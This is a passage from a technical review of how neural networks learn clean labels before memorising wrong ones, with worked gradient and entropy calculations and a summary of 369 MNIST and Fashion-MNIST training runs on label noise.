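Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, prove that a small convolutional network learns correct labels before wrong ones. Each input has two patches, one carrying a signal that depends on the true class and the other carrying random noise. The network has one trainable layer of m ReLU units and is trained on n examples. After a number of steps proportional to nm/(ησ²d), where η is the step size and σ² is the variance of the noise in d dimensions, it classifies every clean example correctly and assigns every mislabelled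 one to its true class. Later, it fits a constant fraction of the examples with their wrong labels. The upper bound on the step at which this happens grows in inverse proportion to the target loss.

This predicts a window of training in which memorisation happens, but only under narrow conditions. The dimension must exceed a constant times n², so 1,000 examples need more than a million dimensions. Also, n times the squared length of the signal must stay in a fixed proportion to the squared length of one example's noise, which keeps the pull of the whole class comparable with an example's pull on itself. In the linear illustration above, n times the squared signal length was 120 times the squared noise length. For a ResNet trained on photographs, the timing of memorisation still has to be measured by experiment.

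### The same gradient in a deep network

In a deep network, the gradient has the same form. For one example, it is the derivative of the class scores with respect to the parameters, multiplied by p − y, where p is the list of class probabilities and y is a list with 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. The label affects the gradient only through p − y.

Suppose a network gives an image of a dog the probabilities 0.90 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.05 for "fish". If the given label is "dog", p − y (the predicted probabilities minus the label) is (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05), and a training step raises the score for "dog" slightly. If the given label is "cat", p − y is (0.90, −0.95, 0.05), and the step lowers the score for "dog" and raises the score for "cat". The entry for "dog" is then nine times as large as with the correct label, and the entry for "cat" is nineteen times as large, ignoring sign.

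Clean images still prevail early on, because there are more of them. Suppose there are 1,000 dogs, 200 of them mislabelled, and the network gives all of them the same probability of being a dog. The total upward push on the score for "dog" is then:

| Probability of "dog" | Push from 800 clean images | Push from 200 mislabelled images | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +720 | −20 | +700 |
| 0.50 | +400 | −100 | +300 |
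| 0.80 | +160 | −160 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +40 | −190 | −150 |

A network that could not tell the 1,000 images apart would settle at 0.80. To reduce the loss further, a network has to use details that differ between the images, which an overparameterised network can do.

The pattern of noise also affects which scores rise. Symmetric noise across ten classes puts about 22 of the 200 wrong labels on "cat". If the network gives each class a probability of 0.10, those 22 images push the score for "cat" up by about 20, while the other 978 push it down by about 98. Under pair-flip noise, all 200 wrong labels might be "cat", and they would push its score up by 180 while the other 800 images push it down by 80. The score for "dog" still rises faster, but the score for "cat" now rises too.

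This calculation adds up pushes on the outputs, but training changes the parameters, so the sum is a fair guide only if images of the same class affect the parameters in similar ways. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023) tested this assumption in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*. For an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with random weights, they derived the angle between the parameter derivatives for two inputs from the angle between the inputs. By their formula, inputs 30° apart have derivatives about 37° apart, and perpendicular inputs have derivatives about 81° apart. Similar images therefore move the parameters in similar directions from the start of training.

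In a two-class problem, a wrong label reverses the sign of p − y, and so reverses the direction of the example's gradient. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin found that, before training, the summed gradient of the mislabelled examples pointed almost exactly opposite to that of the clean examples from the same class. Because there were more clean examples, the wrong labels shortened the training step but barely changed its direction. Early in training, the loss fell on almost every clean example and rose on almost every mislabelled one. The clean gradients gradually stopped dominating around the point where test error was lowest, and the network then began to fit the wrong labels.

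Measurements of p − y in deep networks show the same reversal. Liu, Razavian and colleagues plotted its entry for the true class in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Clean images had larger values early in training, and mislabelled images had larger values later. Lu and He found the same order with 60% symmetric noise. These plots support the explanation, but they don't measure the whole gradient because they leave out its other factor, the derivative of the scores.

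Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs*, tracked the first-layer weights of two-layer ReLU networks. Label noise at first slowed the growth of these weights but left their directions largely unchanged. This fits the table, where the net push in the first row is 700, compared with 900 if all the labels were correct. Later, clean and mislabelled examples began to compete over the size and direction of the weights. On MNIST, these forces could balance before memorisation began, and the network could then memorise wrong labels without greatly distorting its first layer. That agrees with the earlier finding that networks can reproduce wrong labels while their inner layers keep much of the information about the true classes.

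### When wrong labels come first

The argument fails if examples with the same true label do not resemble one another. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, studied such a task, addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 60 + 70 = 17. The network receives a pair of numbers, each represented by switching on one of 113 inputs, and the 113 possible answers are the classes. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 pairs, after replacing some of the answers with random wrong ones.

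Training was full-batch, so every step used the whole training set. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers sooner than the correct ones. The difference was modest and largest at low noise rates, and it appeared in small and large networks and with four training algorithms. The networks learned the rule much later, often long after fitting every training label. Even with 80% of the answers wrong, Liu and Lu could recover the rule almost perfectly by keeping only the dominant frequency in each unit's weights.

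They explain the order by splitting the gradient into G_c, summed over the clean examples, and G_n, summed over the mislabelled ones. A small step along the total gradient lowers the loss per mislabelled example at a rate proportional to

(|G_n|² + G_c · G_n)/N_n,

where N_n is the number of mislabelled examples. The rate for clean examples has the same form. At the start of training, G_c · G_n was negative, so the two groups partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive. Liu and Lu attribute the faster progress on wrong labels to the small size of the mislabelled group, which lets each of its members receive a stronger push.

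Group size alone can't make the mislabelled examples improve faster. G_c · G_n is negative, so dividing it by the smaller N_n slows the mislabelled examples more than the clean ones. The mislabelled examples can improve faster only if |G_n|²/N_n is larger than |G_c|²/N_c. Individual gradients should be of similar size before training, since no answer is yet more probable than the others. The gradients of the clean examples therefore likely cancel one another more than those of the mislabelled examples do.

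A possible reason is that the correct labels in addition work against each other until the network has found a representation that captures the rule. Two different pairs that share a number in the same position always have different sums. Training on 3 + 5 = 8 raises the score of 8 for other pairs that begin with 3, and 8 is wrong for all of them. Random wrong labels conflict slightly less, because pairs that share a number are sometimes given the same wrong answer. This would also explain why the gap narrows at high noise rates, where fewer correct labels remain to conflict.

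Models sometimes learn arithmetic in the usual order. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on four-digit addition and on a task that requires combining two facts at first treat wrongly labelled examples much like clean ones and memorise them later. Full-batch training alone does not reverse the order either, since the linear theorem of Liu, Razavian and colleagues assumes full-batch gradient descent. Liu and Lu argue that small batches should weaken the reversal, because a step that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch rarely helps with those in the next.

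Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST, but the evidence is weak. They trained a three-layer perceptron with the full batch, so each epoch was a single step. After the first epoch, with 5% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the given label for 10.87% of the mislabelled images and 2.86% of the clean ones. With 20% wrong, the figures were 10.75% and 2.89%. By the second epoch, the order had reversed. The network predicted the given label for 6.47% of the mislabelled images and 46.29% of the clean ones with 5% of the labels wrong, and for 5.71% and 48.09% with 20% wrong.

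A network that had memorised nothing would produce almost the same figures. Suppose it predicts the true class for 2.86% of all images, regardless of their given labels, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes. It then predicts a wrong class for 97.14% of the mislabelled images, and a ninth of these predictions match the given label, which makes its accuracy on wrong labels 10.8%. The same calculation for the second epoch gives 6.0% at 5% noise and 5.8% at 20% noise. The higher accuracy on wrong labels after the first step therefore reflects how rarely the network predicted the true class, and is not a sign that it had begun to learn the wrong labels.

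## The entropy of one mislabelled example, calculated through training

With one assumption, we can calculate how the predictive entropy of a mislabelled example changes as probability moves from its true class to its wrong label. Suppose a dataset with ten classes contains a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". Early in training, the network gives most of the probability to "dog", but by the end it gives nearly all of it to "cat".

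### One class against the other nine

Let a be the probability on the given label, "cat". The other nine classes share the remaining 1 − a. Divide each of their probabilities by 1 − a, so that the nine sum to one, and let R be the entropy of that renormalised distribution. The predictive entropy then splits into two parts:

H = h(a) + (1 − a)R, where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

The first part is the uncertainty about whether the answer is "cat". The second is the uncertainty about which other class it is, weighted by the probability that it isn't "cat".

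The assumption is that R stays fixed while a grows, so "cat" takes probability from the other nine classes in proportion to what each of them has. This holds exactly if the score of "cat" rises and the other nine scores stay put, because softmax sets the ratio of two probabilities by the difference between their scores. The slope of the curve is then

dH/da = ln((1 − a)/a) − R.

When a is close to zero, the logarithm is large and the entropy rises with a. The logarithm shrinks as a grows, and it equals R when a = 1/(1 + e^R). The entropy peaks there at ln(1 + e^R), then falls to zero as a approaches one.

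e^R is the number of equally likely classes that would have entropy R. If the distribution over the other nine classes has the same entropy as 2.3 equally likely classes, the output's entropy peaks when "cat" has probability 1/3.3, or about 0.30. The whole output then has the same entropy as 3.3 equally likely classes.

### Where the curve starts

The starting values of a and R depend on what the network outputs before it memorises anything. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) gives the relation that determines this output. Let p list the probabilities that an input belongs to each class, and let T be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i gets the label j. The probabilities that the input gets each label are then Tᵀp. The expected cross-entropy loss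 is lowest when the network outputs these probabilities. For a photograph that certainly shows a dog, they are the "dog" row of T.

With 20% symmetric noise, the row has 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2/9, or about 0.022, for each other class. A network that cannot distinguish one dog image from another again settles at this output. Its average loss on dog images and the entropy of its output are then both 0.940. If it gave every dog image 98% on "dog" and spread the rest evenly over the other classes, its average loss would be 1.238. For N classes and noise rate τ, the entropy of this starting output is h(τ) + τ ln(N − 1).

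Two theorems suggest that gradient descent passes close to this output. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied a linear classifier on two-class data with labels drawn at random from a logistic model. If training stops at the right step, the classifier's probabilities approach those of the logistic model as the number of examples grows. If training continues to convergence, they do not, and the expected loss on new data becomes infinite. The right step depends on the true model, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. A logistic model can't represent labels that flip 20% of the time for every input, because its probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, proved the corresponding result for shallow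 ReLU networks on two-class data with a general distribution, which covers such labels.

Real networks may be more confident than this. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama trained a small perceptron on three Gaussian classes with noisy labels, and it gave probabilities more extreme than any mixture of the rows of T allows. It was much more overconfident than with clean labels. However, memorised labels also produce extreme outputs, so this experiment does not show that networks are overconfident in the true class before memorisation begins. The calculation below therefore includes a second starting point, with 98% on "dog" and the other 2% spread evenly.

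That second output is also the best one for a network that has learned only the classes when 2% of the labels are wrong. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at this noise rate, with 1,000 of the 50,000 labels flipped. At the point where early stopping would end training, the network predicted the true class for about 70% of the 1,000 mislabelled images, and by epoch 400 it did so for none of them. The output for a single hard image varied so widely from batch to batch that its movement towards the true class, and then towards the wrong label, was visible only after they had applied a moving average. The smooth curves calculated here correspond to that average.

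### From 0.940 nats to a peak of 1.207

At 20% symmetric noise, the mislabelled dog starts with 0.8 on "dog" and 0.0222 on each of the other nine classes, including "cat". So a = 0.0222, and the other nine classes share 0.9778. After renormalising, "dog" has 0.8/0.9778 = 0.8182 and each of the remaining eight has 0.0227. Their entropy is

R = −0.8182 ln 0.8182 − 8 × 0.0227 ln 0.0227 = 0.164 + 0.688 = 0.852.

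Then e^R is 2.345, the peak comes at a = 1/3.345 = 0.299, and the entropy there is ln 3.345 = 1.207.

| Probability of "cat" (given label) | Probability of "dog" (true class) | Entropy (nats) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 0.80 | 0.940 | start |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.092 | |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.207 | entropy peaks |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.157 | predicted class flips |
| 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.946 | entropy almost back to its starting value |
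| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.410 | |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.065 | |

The entropy peaks while the network still predicts "dog" by a wide margin. The predicted class flips to "cat" only at a = 0.45, when the entropy has already started to fall. The same steps give the other cases:

| Start | Entropy at start | Entropy at peak | a at start | a at peak | a when predicted class flips | a when entropy is back at its start |
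|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noise | 0.940 | 1.207 | 0.022 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 40% noise | 1.552 | 1.648 | 0.044 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 60% noise | 1.991 | 2.014 | 0.067 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 80% noise | 2.258 | 2.260 | 0.089 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 98% on the true class | 0.142 | 0.758 | 0.002 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The entropy rises by 0.27 nats at 20% noise, 0.10 at 40%, 0.02 at 60% and 0.002 at 80%. At high noise rates, the network is already so unsure of the class that its entropy is near the maximum of 2.303 nats, and only a small gain in the given label's probability brings it to the peak. When the network starts out 98% sure of the true class, the entropy rises by 0.62 nats, to more than five times its starting value. The rise is therefore large only when the noise rate is low or the network is overconfident early in training.

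### Clean, hard and ambiguous examples

Before memorisation starts, the network gives a correctly labelled dog the same output as the mislabelled one, so its entropy is also 0.940 at 20% noise. But its given label is "dog", so its a is already 0.8. The other nine classes are equally likely, which means R = ln 9 and entropy peaks at a = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the noise rate is below 90%, a clean example of this kind starts past the peak, and its entropy only falls as the network fits its label.

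Not every clean example starts there. Suppose a photograph of a husky is correctly labelled, but the network gives 0.8 to "wolf" and 0.022 to each other class. Then a is 0.022 and R is 0.852, as for the mislabelled dog, and the entropy follows exactly the same curve, because the formula depends only on the probability of the given label and the spread of the rest. The entropy of a hard clean example can therefore rise and fall just as it does for a mislabelled one.

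Conversely, some mislabelled examples should show no rise in entropy. One example is an image of a wolf that is labelled "husky" and looks 60% like a wolf and 40% like a husky. At 20% symmetric noise, Tᵀp is 0.489 for "wolf", 0.333 for "husky" and 0.022 for each of the other eight classes. R is then 1.134 and the peak lies at a = 0.24. The image starts at a = 0.33, past the peak, so its entropy falls from 1.39 to zero while the network memorises the wrong label. Labelling errors between near-identical species, such as the sidewinder and the viper in ImageNet, behave this way if the network finds the two classes as hard to tell apart as the annotators did.

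### How long the rise lasts

To turn the curve into a timetable, suppose that training raises the score of the given label at a rate proportional to 1 − a, as the cross-entropy gradient does, and that nothing else changes. The time to get from one value of a to another is then the difference between the two values of

ln(a/(1 − a)) + 1/(1 − a).

One unit of time is how long the score would take to rise by 1 if a stayed close to zero. At 20% noise, the mislabelled dog takes 3.3 units to reach its entropy peak and another 3.0 to return to its starting entropy. It takes a further 8.7 units to reach a = 0.9, and 92 more to reach 0.99. The entropy therefore peaks quite early, but the last of it disappears very slowly.

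A run with a limited number of epochs can end anywhere on this curve. If it ends before a = 0.65, the example is more uncertain than it was before memorisation started, even though the network predicts the wrong label from a = 0.45 onwards. The memorised fraction counts top predictions, so it would include this example as soon as the top prediction flipped to the wrong label, when the entropy is still 1.157. At 60% noise, the entropy returns to its starting value at a = 0.21, before the flip at 0.30, so any example that counts as memorised is also less uncertain than it was at the start. In the case that starts with 98% on the true class, the example stays more uncertain than at the start until a = 0.97.

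The rise is also easy to miss in an average over the whole training set. On the same timetable, when the mislabelled dog's entropy peaks at 1.207, a clean dog's probability on its given label has risen from 0.80 to 0.87 and its entropy has fallen from 0.940 to 0.664. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the mean entropy has by then fallen from 0.94 to 0.77. The mean entropy also fell over training at every noise rate in the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes. To see the rise, one has to know which examples are mislabelled and plot them separately.

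### If the other classes move too

Assuming that R stays fixed is convenient but not quite accurate, because a gradient descent step on one example changes every class score, not only the score of the given label.

In the simplest version, training on the example affects only that example's scores, and each score moves by its entry of y − p, the label minus the output. The score of "cat" rises as before. Each other score falls in proportion to its probability, so at the start the score of "dog" falls 36 times as fast as that of "fish". The score of "dog" therefore falls relative to those of the eight bystander classes as well as that of "cat", and R grows.

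This version also has an exact solution. If z is the score of one of the nine other classes, its rate of change is −e^z divided by the sum of all ten exponentials, so e^(−z) grows at the same rate for all nine. With scores equal to log-probabilities at the start, e^(−z) is 1.25 for "dog" and 45 for each bystander. When both have grown by 3.6, to 4.85 and 48.6, "dog" is only 10 times as probable as a bystander. The entries of y − p sum to zero, so the score of "cat" rises by the total that the other scores fall, which determines all ten probabilities. "Dog" then has 39%, "cat" has 30% and the eight bystanders together have 31%, up from 18%. The entropy is 1.74.

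| Start | Entropy at start | Peak if R is fixed | Peak if every score moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noise | 0.94 | 1.21 | 1.74 |
| 40% noise | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.93 |
| 60% noise | 1.99 | 2.01 | 2.10 |
| 80% noise | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 98% on the true class | 0.14 | 0.76 | 1.28 |

The entropy still rises a lot at low noise and hardly at all at 80%, but at 20% noise the rise is three times as large as with R fixed. The predicted class also flips earlier, at a = 0.35, and the entropy stays above its starting value until a = 0.78, so a run that stops early would leave the network uncertain about more examples.

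Which version is closer to a real network depends on the other images. Ren and colleagues describe two influences on the network's prediction for an example. One is the example's own label, and the other is similar examples, which move the prediction towards the class they share. If training on the other dog images raises the score of "dog" as fast as training on the mislabelled image lowers it, R changes little. If their influence has faded because the network already fits them, the second version is closer.

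R can also shrink if the network becomes surer that the image shows a dog, so that the eight bystander classes lose their probability before "cat" gains any. At 20% noise, once R is below 0.44, the entropy first falls and later rises to a peak of ln(1 + e^R), which is below its starting value of 0.94. There is therefore a rise from the lowest point, but not from the earlier plateau.

In both versions, "dog" stays ahead of every bystander class, so the top prediction can only be "dog" or "cat". In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs at 80% noise, however, the share of mislabelled examples predicted as neither the true class nor the given label reached 36% around epoch 16. The cause is probably other images that resemble the dog but have different wrong labels, which a calculation for a single example cannot include. Learning to call those images "ship" or "frog" also raises the scores for "ship" and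 "frog" on the dog image.

### Near-duplicates

The formula assumes that a can reach one, which requires the network to tell the mislabelled image apart from all others. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) considers an input that appears several times in the training set, each time with an independently drawn label, and defines memorising it as reproducing the empirical frequencies of its labels. If the same photograph of a dog appears five times, four times as "dog" and once as "cat", the network that fits best gives all five copies 0.8 on "dog" and 0.2 on "cat". The entropy is then 0.500, however long training lasts, and the network never predicts "cat".

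With R fixed at 0.852, the formula would give 1.18 at a = 0.2, more than twice the correct value. The error comes from assuming that the eight bystander classes keep their share. None of the five copies has any of their labels, so their probabilities go to zero, and so does R. The entropy drops from 0.940 and settles at 0.500, rather than rising towards a peak and then falling to zero.

If the copies are similar but not identical, Liu argues that a deep network memorises each label separately, so each copy would end with low entropy. A small network may be unable to do this. When Liu trained a two-layer network on points in a plane, with one class in a ball and the other in a ring around it, 20% random noise made the network's boundary between the classes less certain and more gradual.

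### Pair-flip noise

Under pair-flip noise that turns "dog" into "cat", the starting output has 1 − τ on "dog", τ on "cat" and almost nothing elsewhere. Only one other class has any probability, so R stays at zero, and the assumption introduces no error as long as the remaining classes stay negligible. The entropy is then h(a), which peaks at ln 2, or 0.693, when a is one half. The predicted class changes at the same point.

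At 10% pair-flip noise, the entropy of a mislabelled dog rises from 0.325 to a peak of 0.693, then falls. The peak is the same at higher noise rates, but the entropy starts at 0.500 at 20% noise and 0.673 at 40%, so at 40% it rises by only 0.02. It returns to its starting value when a, the probability the network gives to the example's training label, reaches 1 − τ. At 20% noise, a run that ends before a = 0.8 therefore leaves the network more uncertain about the example than it was before it began memorising the label. Clean dogs start at a = 1 − τ, which is above one half at all these rates, so their entropy only falls.

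*Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem consistent with this two-class picture, but for a different kind of training. A two-class linear classifier learns from its own predicted labels, and its boundary gradually rotates towards the best one. In two dimensions, an example's entropy rises and then falls if the boundary passes over it. The boundary never reaches most examples, and their entropy changes in only one direction. Memorisation under pair-flip noise also moves a boundary across the mislabelled example, but it leaves that example on the wrong side.

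## Memorisation and entropy measured in 369 runs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

To compare the calculated curves with a real network, we need a training set whose wrong labels are known and a record of the network's outputs throughout training. Baygorrea and Gomes made such a record in November 2026. They trained the same small network 369 times, varying the label noise and the training procedure, and measured how much of the noise it had memorised after each epoch.

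### The network and the runs

The network is a perceptron with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and ten outputs. It has 669,706 parameters, about 11 for each of the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The main runs lasted 200 epochs and used Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. They kept the learning rate, which sets the overall step size, at 0.001 and used no dropout or weight decay.

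Of the 89 main runs, 60 used symmetric noise, with ten random seeds at each of six noise rates from 0 to 100%. Another 20 used labels unrelated to the images, because the experimenters had either redrawn every label from all ten classes or shuffled the labels among the images. The remaining nine used 40% symmetric noise and paired each of three sets of wrong labels with each of three random starts.

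The other 280 runs covered pair-flip noise (40 runs), Fashion-MNIST (80) and four changes to the training procedure (160). Baygorrea and Gomes planned them after seeing the main results and call them exploratory. All 369 runs used the same architecture on small, simple images, and the probability of a wrong label never depended on the image. The results may therefore differ for convolutional networks, larger datasets and real labelling errors, which are more common on ambiguous images.

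### When the network memorised the wrong labels

The table gives the average timeline over ten seeds under symmetric noise. The three memorisation columns give the epochs at which the memorised fraction reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Noise rate | Best test accuracy (epoch) | 10% memorised | 50% memorised | 90% memorised | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% (109.1) | | | | 98.5% |
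| 20% | 97.3% (5.6) | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% (4.9) | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% (4.1) | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% (3.1) | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, when the network had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation passed 10% about six or seven epochs later. This gap may be related to the balance between clean and mislabelled examples that Kaltampanidis and colleagues observed on MNIST before memorisation.

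The noise rate had little effect on when memorisation started. When it rose from 20% to 80%, the network took only five more epochs to memorise half of the wrong labels, but it took until epoch 72 instead of epoch 44 to memorise 90% of them.

The final test accuracies are close to the share of correct labels in the training set (80%, 60%, 40% and 20%). Copying the given label of a single training image of the same digit would give about the same accuracy. The network was 5.5 points more accurate than this at 20% noise, but no more accurate at 80% noise.

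### Which runs interpolated

After 200 epochs, the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels at every noise rate, but none of the main runs with wrong labels had interpolated. Baygorrea and Gomes define interpolation as 99.9% accuracy on the given labels, which allows 60 errors in 60,000. At 20% noise, final accuracy was 99.2%, or about 480 errors. About 250 of these were on mislabelled images, because the network had memorised 97.9% of the 12,000 wrong labels. The rest were on correctly labelled images.

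Changing the optimiser made a large difference:

| Training procedure (symmetric noise, 20% to 80%) | Share of runs that interpolated |
|---|---|
| Adam, constant learning rate | 0% |
| Adam with weight decay | 3% |
| Adam, learning rate falling along a cosine curve | 75% |
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | 100% |

Stochastic gradient descent interpolated at a median epoch of 113 to 122 when some labels were wrong, and at epoch 18 when all were correct. Adam with the falling learning rate interpolated at noise rates up to 60% but not at 80%. Doubling the constant-rate runs to 400 epochs raised the memorised fraction to about 98% at 80% and 100% noise, but these runs still did not interpolate.

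Adam's scaling rule may explain why the constant-rate runs never finished. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, point out that Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. As a network fits its labels, the gradients shrink and so does the average, so the same gradient produces a larger step. On the function θ²/2, ordinary gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. Adam failed at far smaller rates, with the loss falling steadily and then jumping. Each jump came when the learning rate divided by the square root of the running average reached about 38. With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, the stability limit for this function is also 38 (2 × 1.9/0.1).

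They saw similar jumps in small perceptrons, in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in Transformers. A jump in the loss could undo the network's fit to some labels, including correct ones, and a falling learning rate would make jumps less likely. This explanation agrees with the results above, but Baygorrea and Gomes did not test it.

### The chance level of the memorised fraction

A network can predict a wrong given label without having memorised it. For example, it might predict "4" for a fifth of all threes because those threes look like fours to it, or because many threes in the training set have the label "4". Some of the threes labelled "4" will be among these by coincidence, and the memorised fraction will include them. The chance level is the memorised fraction that would result if the predictions did not depend on which examples were mislabelled.

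Under symmetric noise at rates up to 80%, the chance level after one epoch was at most 2.1%, so it hardly affects the timeline. Under pair-flip noise at 40%, it was 19.4% after one epoch, and the network predicted the wrong given label for 21.0% of the mislabelled images. Liu and Lu's early MNIST results, with about 11% accuracy on wrong labels after a single step, had a similar cause.

Ignoring the chance level makes memorisation appear to start too early. By the raw fraction, the network had memorised 10% of the wrong labels after 9.2 epochs at 10% pair-flip noise and after 1.8 epochs at 40% noise. After a correction for chance, the figures were 9.7 and 6.9 epochs, so memorisation still started earlier at the higher noise rate, but by a smaller margin.

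When every label is wrong, the chance level is about 11%, but the labels still contain information. An image of a three is never labelled "3", so the network can learn to rule out that class. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, call such labels complementary and prove that a classifier can learn the classes from them alone. With 100% symmetric noise, the best output for an image of a three is zero for "3" and one ninth for each other class, so the network should almost never choose the right answer. Test accuracy was 0.5% on MNIST and 1.6% on Fashion-MNIST, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

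When Baygorrea and Gomes redrew or shuffled all the labels instead, so that about a tenth remained correct by chance, test accuracy was 10.1%. These labels were also harder to fit. By epoch 200 the network had memorised 86% of the redrawn labels and 88% of the shuffled ones, compared with 96% when every label was wrong. An experiment on random labels therefore has to keep the ones that happen to be correct. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) did so in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* by counting an example as randomly labelled even if its label had not changed.

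### An information budget for the predictions

The memorised fraction looks only at the top prediction. To include the full probabilities, Baygorrea and Gomes divide the entropy of the network's average output into four parts. Let X be a randomly chosen training image, Y its true label and Ỹ its given label, and let Ŷ be a class drawn at random using the probabilities that the network outputs for X. Then

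H(average output) = average H + I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) + I(Ŷ; X | Y, Ỹ).

Here I(A; B | C) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A when C is already known. The first term on the right is the mean predictive entropy. The second, the signal, is the information the predictions carry about the true class. The third, the memorisation term, is the information they carry about the given label beyond what the true class provides. The last, heterogeneity, covers differences between images with the same true class and the same given label.

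MNIST's classes are nearly equal in size, so the left side stays close to its maximum, ln 10. Dividing every term by ln 10 gives shares that add up to about one. The first two rows of the next table are calculated for 20% symmetric noise. In the first, the network identifies each image's true class but gives every image of a class the same output, 0.8 on the true class and 0.022 on each of the others. In the second, it predicts every given label with certainty.

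| Stage (20% symmetric noise) | Mean entropy | Signal | Memorisation | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes learned, nothing memorised | 0.408 | 0.592 | 0 | 0 |
| Every given label memorised | 0 | 0.592 | 0.408 | 0 |
| Measured at epoch 200 | below 0.01 | 0.590 | 0.382 | about 0.02 |

Memorisation converts uncertainty into information about the wrong labels and leaves the signal unchanged. The 0.408 in the first row is the starting entropy for a mislabelled dog, 0.940 nats, divided by ln 10. At higher noise rates, memorisation has to convert a larger share of the entropy. At 80% noise, the memorisation term would be 0.980 once memorisation was complete, but the network had reached only 0.846 by epoch 200. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent, which interpolated the training labels, reached 0.970.

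In theory, the memorisation term is zero when a network's predictions don't depend on the particular errors in the labels. Baygorrea and Gomes checked this by giving test images wrong labels that the network had never seen. At epoch 200, the term was between 0.014 and 0.031 of its maximum for these images, and between 0.86 and 0.94 for training images.

They also calculated the term from the top predictions alone, with the probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. At 20% noise, this version reached half its maximum at epoch 19.9, compared with epoch 23.7 for the version with the full probabilities. At 80% noise, the epochs were 34.0 and 48.2. So the network made many wrong labels its top prediction well before it became confident in them.

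The budget gives less information beyond the memorised fraction than one would expect from its formula. A lower bound calculated from the network's accuracy on clean and mislabelled examples was usually within 0.03 of the measured term. In principle, the budget and the memorised fraction could differ greatly. If a network always answered "5" for threes labelled "4", "6" for threes labelled "5", and so on, its memorised fraction would be zero, although its answers would be enough to identify every wrong label. The closest case in these runs was the temporary rise at 80% noise in predictions that matched neither the true nor the given label.

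### The ten hypotheses

Baygorrea and Gomes set out ten hypotheses, with a numerical criterion for each, in a written protocol before the first main run had finished. They did not register the protocol publicly, and they drew on an earlier pilot study when writing it. Most of the hypotheses concern statistical complexity, which is the normalised entropy of an output multiplied by its normalised squared distance from the uniform output. It is zero for a uniform output and for one that gives a single class all the probability. With ten classes, its maximum is about 0.25, reached when the top class has a probability of about 0.76.

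| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The terms of the budget add up exactly | Supported (errors below 10⁻¹³) |
| The memorisation term is near zero on test images and well above chance on training images | Supported |
| The memorisation term rises with the memorised fraction | Supported (median rank correlation 0.993) |
| Two measures of how much predictions differ between examples peak while the network memorises | Not supported (one peaked then in every run, the other in 55%) |
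| Stopping at the complexity peak gives better test accuracy than stopping at the end or when the loss levels off | Supported, but established stopping rules did far better from 60% noise |
| An example's average complexity detects wrong labels about as well as the best existing score | Not supported (AUROC lower by 0.318) |
| After interpolation, complexity no longer distinguishes runs with wrong labels from clean runs | Not testable, because no main run with wrong labels interpolated |
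| With every label wrong, test accuracy is below chance, and with random labels it is at chance | Supported (0.5% and 10.1%) |
| The complexity peak comes at the same time under other definitions and when the scores are rescaled | Not supported |
| The path of the average output statistics is similar across seeds | Not supported |

The count of five supported and four unsupported hypotheses means little because the criteria were so uneven. The first hypothesis tests the code, and the authors call the criteria for the third, fourth and fifth lenient. The sixth compares a score that ignores the given label with one that uses it.

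The peak of mean complexity did not reliably mark the start of memorisation. At 20% and 40% noise, the peak came around epochs 4 and 6, before memorisation. At 60% and 80%, it came around epochs 20 and 32, during memorisation. At these two higher rates, the peak came close to when the network's confidence, measured as its average top probability, reached 0.6. But confidence rises at those rates mainly because the network is fitting wrong labels, so the experiment cannot separate rising confidence from memorisation. Under pair-flip noise, the peak came within the first two epochs at every rate.

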